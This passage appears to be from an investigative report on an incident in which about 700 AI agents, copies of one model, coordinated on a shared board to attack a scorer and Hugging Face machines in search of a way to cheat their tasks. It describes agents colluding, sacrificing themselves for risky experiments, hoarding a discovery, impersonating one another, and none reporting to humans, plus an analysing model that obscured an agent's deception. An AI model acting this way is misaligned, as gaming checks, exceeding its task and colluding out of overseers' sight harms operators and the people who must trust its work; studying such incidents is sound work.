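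Some agents gave up much more. The group wanted information it could get only through experiments, and an agent that ran one would probably fail its own task. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters to look for volunteers with little of their computing budget left. One agent agreed to test a procedure and promised to report back. Its record ends right after the experiment, and the other agents warned the group not to repeat it.

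Shalizi objected that the sacrificed members of Southampton's team had no reason to take part. The agents that volunteered at OpenAI mostly believed they had little to lose, because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them for having already seen an answer they shouldn't have. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then decided to go ahead because "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

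That belief was wrong. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. A volunteer that thought it was giving up almost nothing may have lost its whole score. The same mistake would have changed the incentives in a tournament, because a designer who thinks a member can't score anyway has no reason to withhold tribute.

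### Signs of temptation

One less willing agent promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. It gave in after another agent argued that it should keep its commitment, since it had no score left to lose and the result would save hundreds of others.

The agent that first suggested one type of experiment planned to try a more ambitious version itself. It cancelled shortly before submitting its task because it estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its own result and would add little to what the group already knew. A third agent considered keeping a discovery to itself for a while, in case a rush of other agents caused somebody to fix the weakness.

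So separate interests did create temptations, which copies wouldn't have if the argument from shared goals is right, but these temptations rarely led to an open break. Training may be part of the reason. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, but the investigators didn't cover how this had affected them.

The agents also had problems that looked like defection but were probably confusion. They developed rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing one another's plans, and some agents ignored them. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and carried on. Anyone could post under any name, and on July 13 an agent admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. At least 19 agents then began using cryptographic signatures and signed 429 messages by the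 end of that day. Like a good handshake, a signature shows who sent a message, but it doesn't show whether the sender will do what it says.

### Who stayed out, and who told

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board didn't join the attack, but not all of them necessarily refused. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% took part, some only briefly. At most about 53 of the 533 stayed out, so some 450 of the non-participants came from outside this group. Most of these were probably not using the board at the time, since the vast majority of agents using it on the afternoon of July 11 joined in. Nothing is known about how the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board would have behaved.

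One agent is known to have refused outright because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another kept taking part but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and a fellow agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. The investigators searched only 10 to 30 records for this kind of reasoning, so there may have been more refusals.

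The clearest prediction from the argument that collusion is unstable is that some agents will report it. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did. If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 1% chance of reporting, the chance that none would report was less than one in a thousand. Either the agents were much less likely than that to report, or their choices weren't independent. Both could easily be true of copies of one model reading the same board.

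This tests the argument only partly, because nobody had offered the agents anything for reporting. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. An operator that wants its agents to defect from their group would have to give them a way to report and a reason to use it. The incident doesn't show whether that would have worked.

The group also didn't last long enough to show whether it would have split up by itself. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably stopped them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. By then the group had existed for less than five days and had not found the general method of cheating it was looking for. Finding one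 might have tested the agents' loyalty more severely, because an agent that could pass its own task would have had more to lose by helping the others.

The investigators themselves relied on AI agents. They had far too much material to read in the time available, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed a lie.
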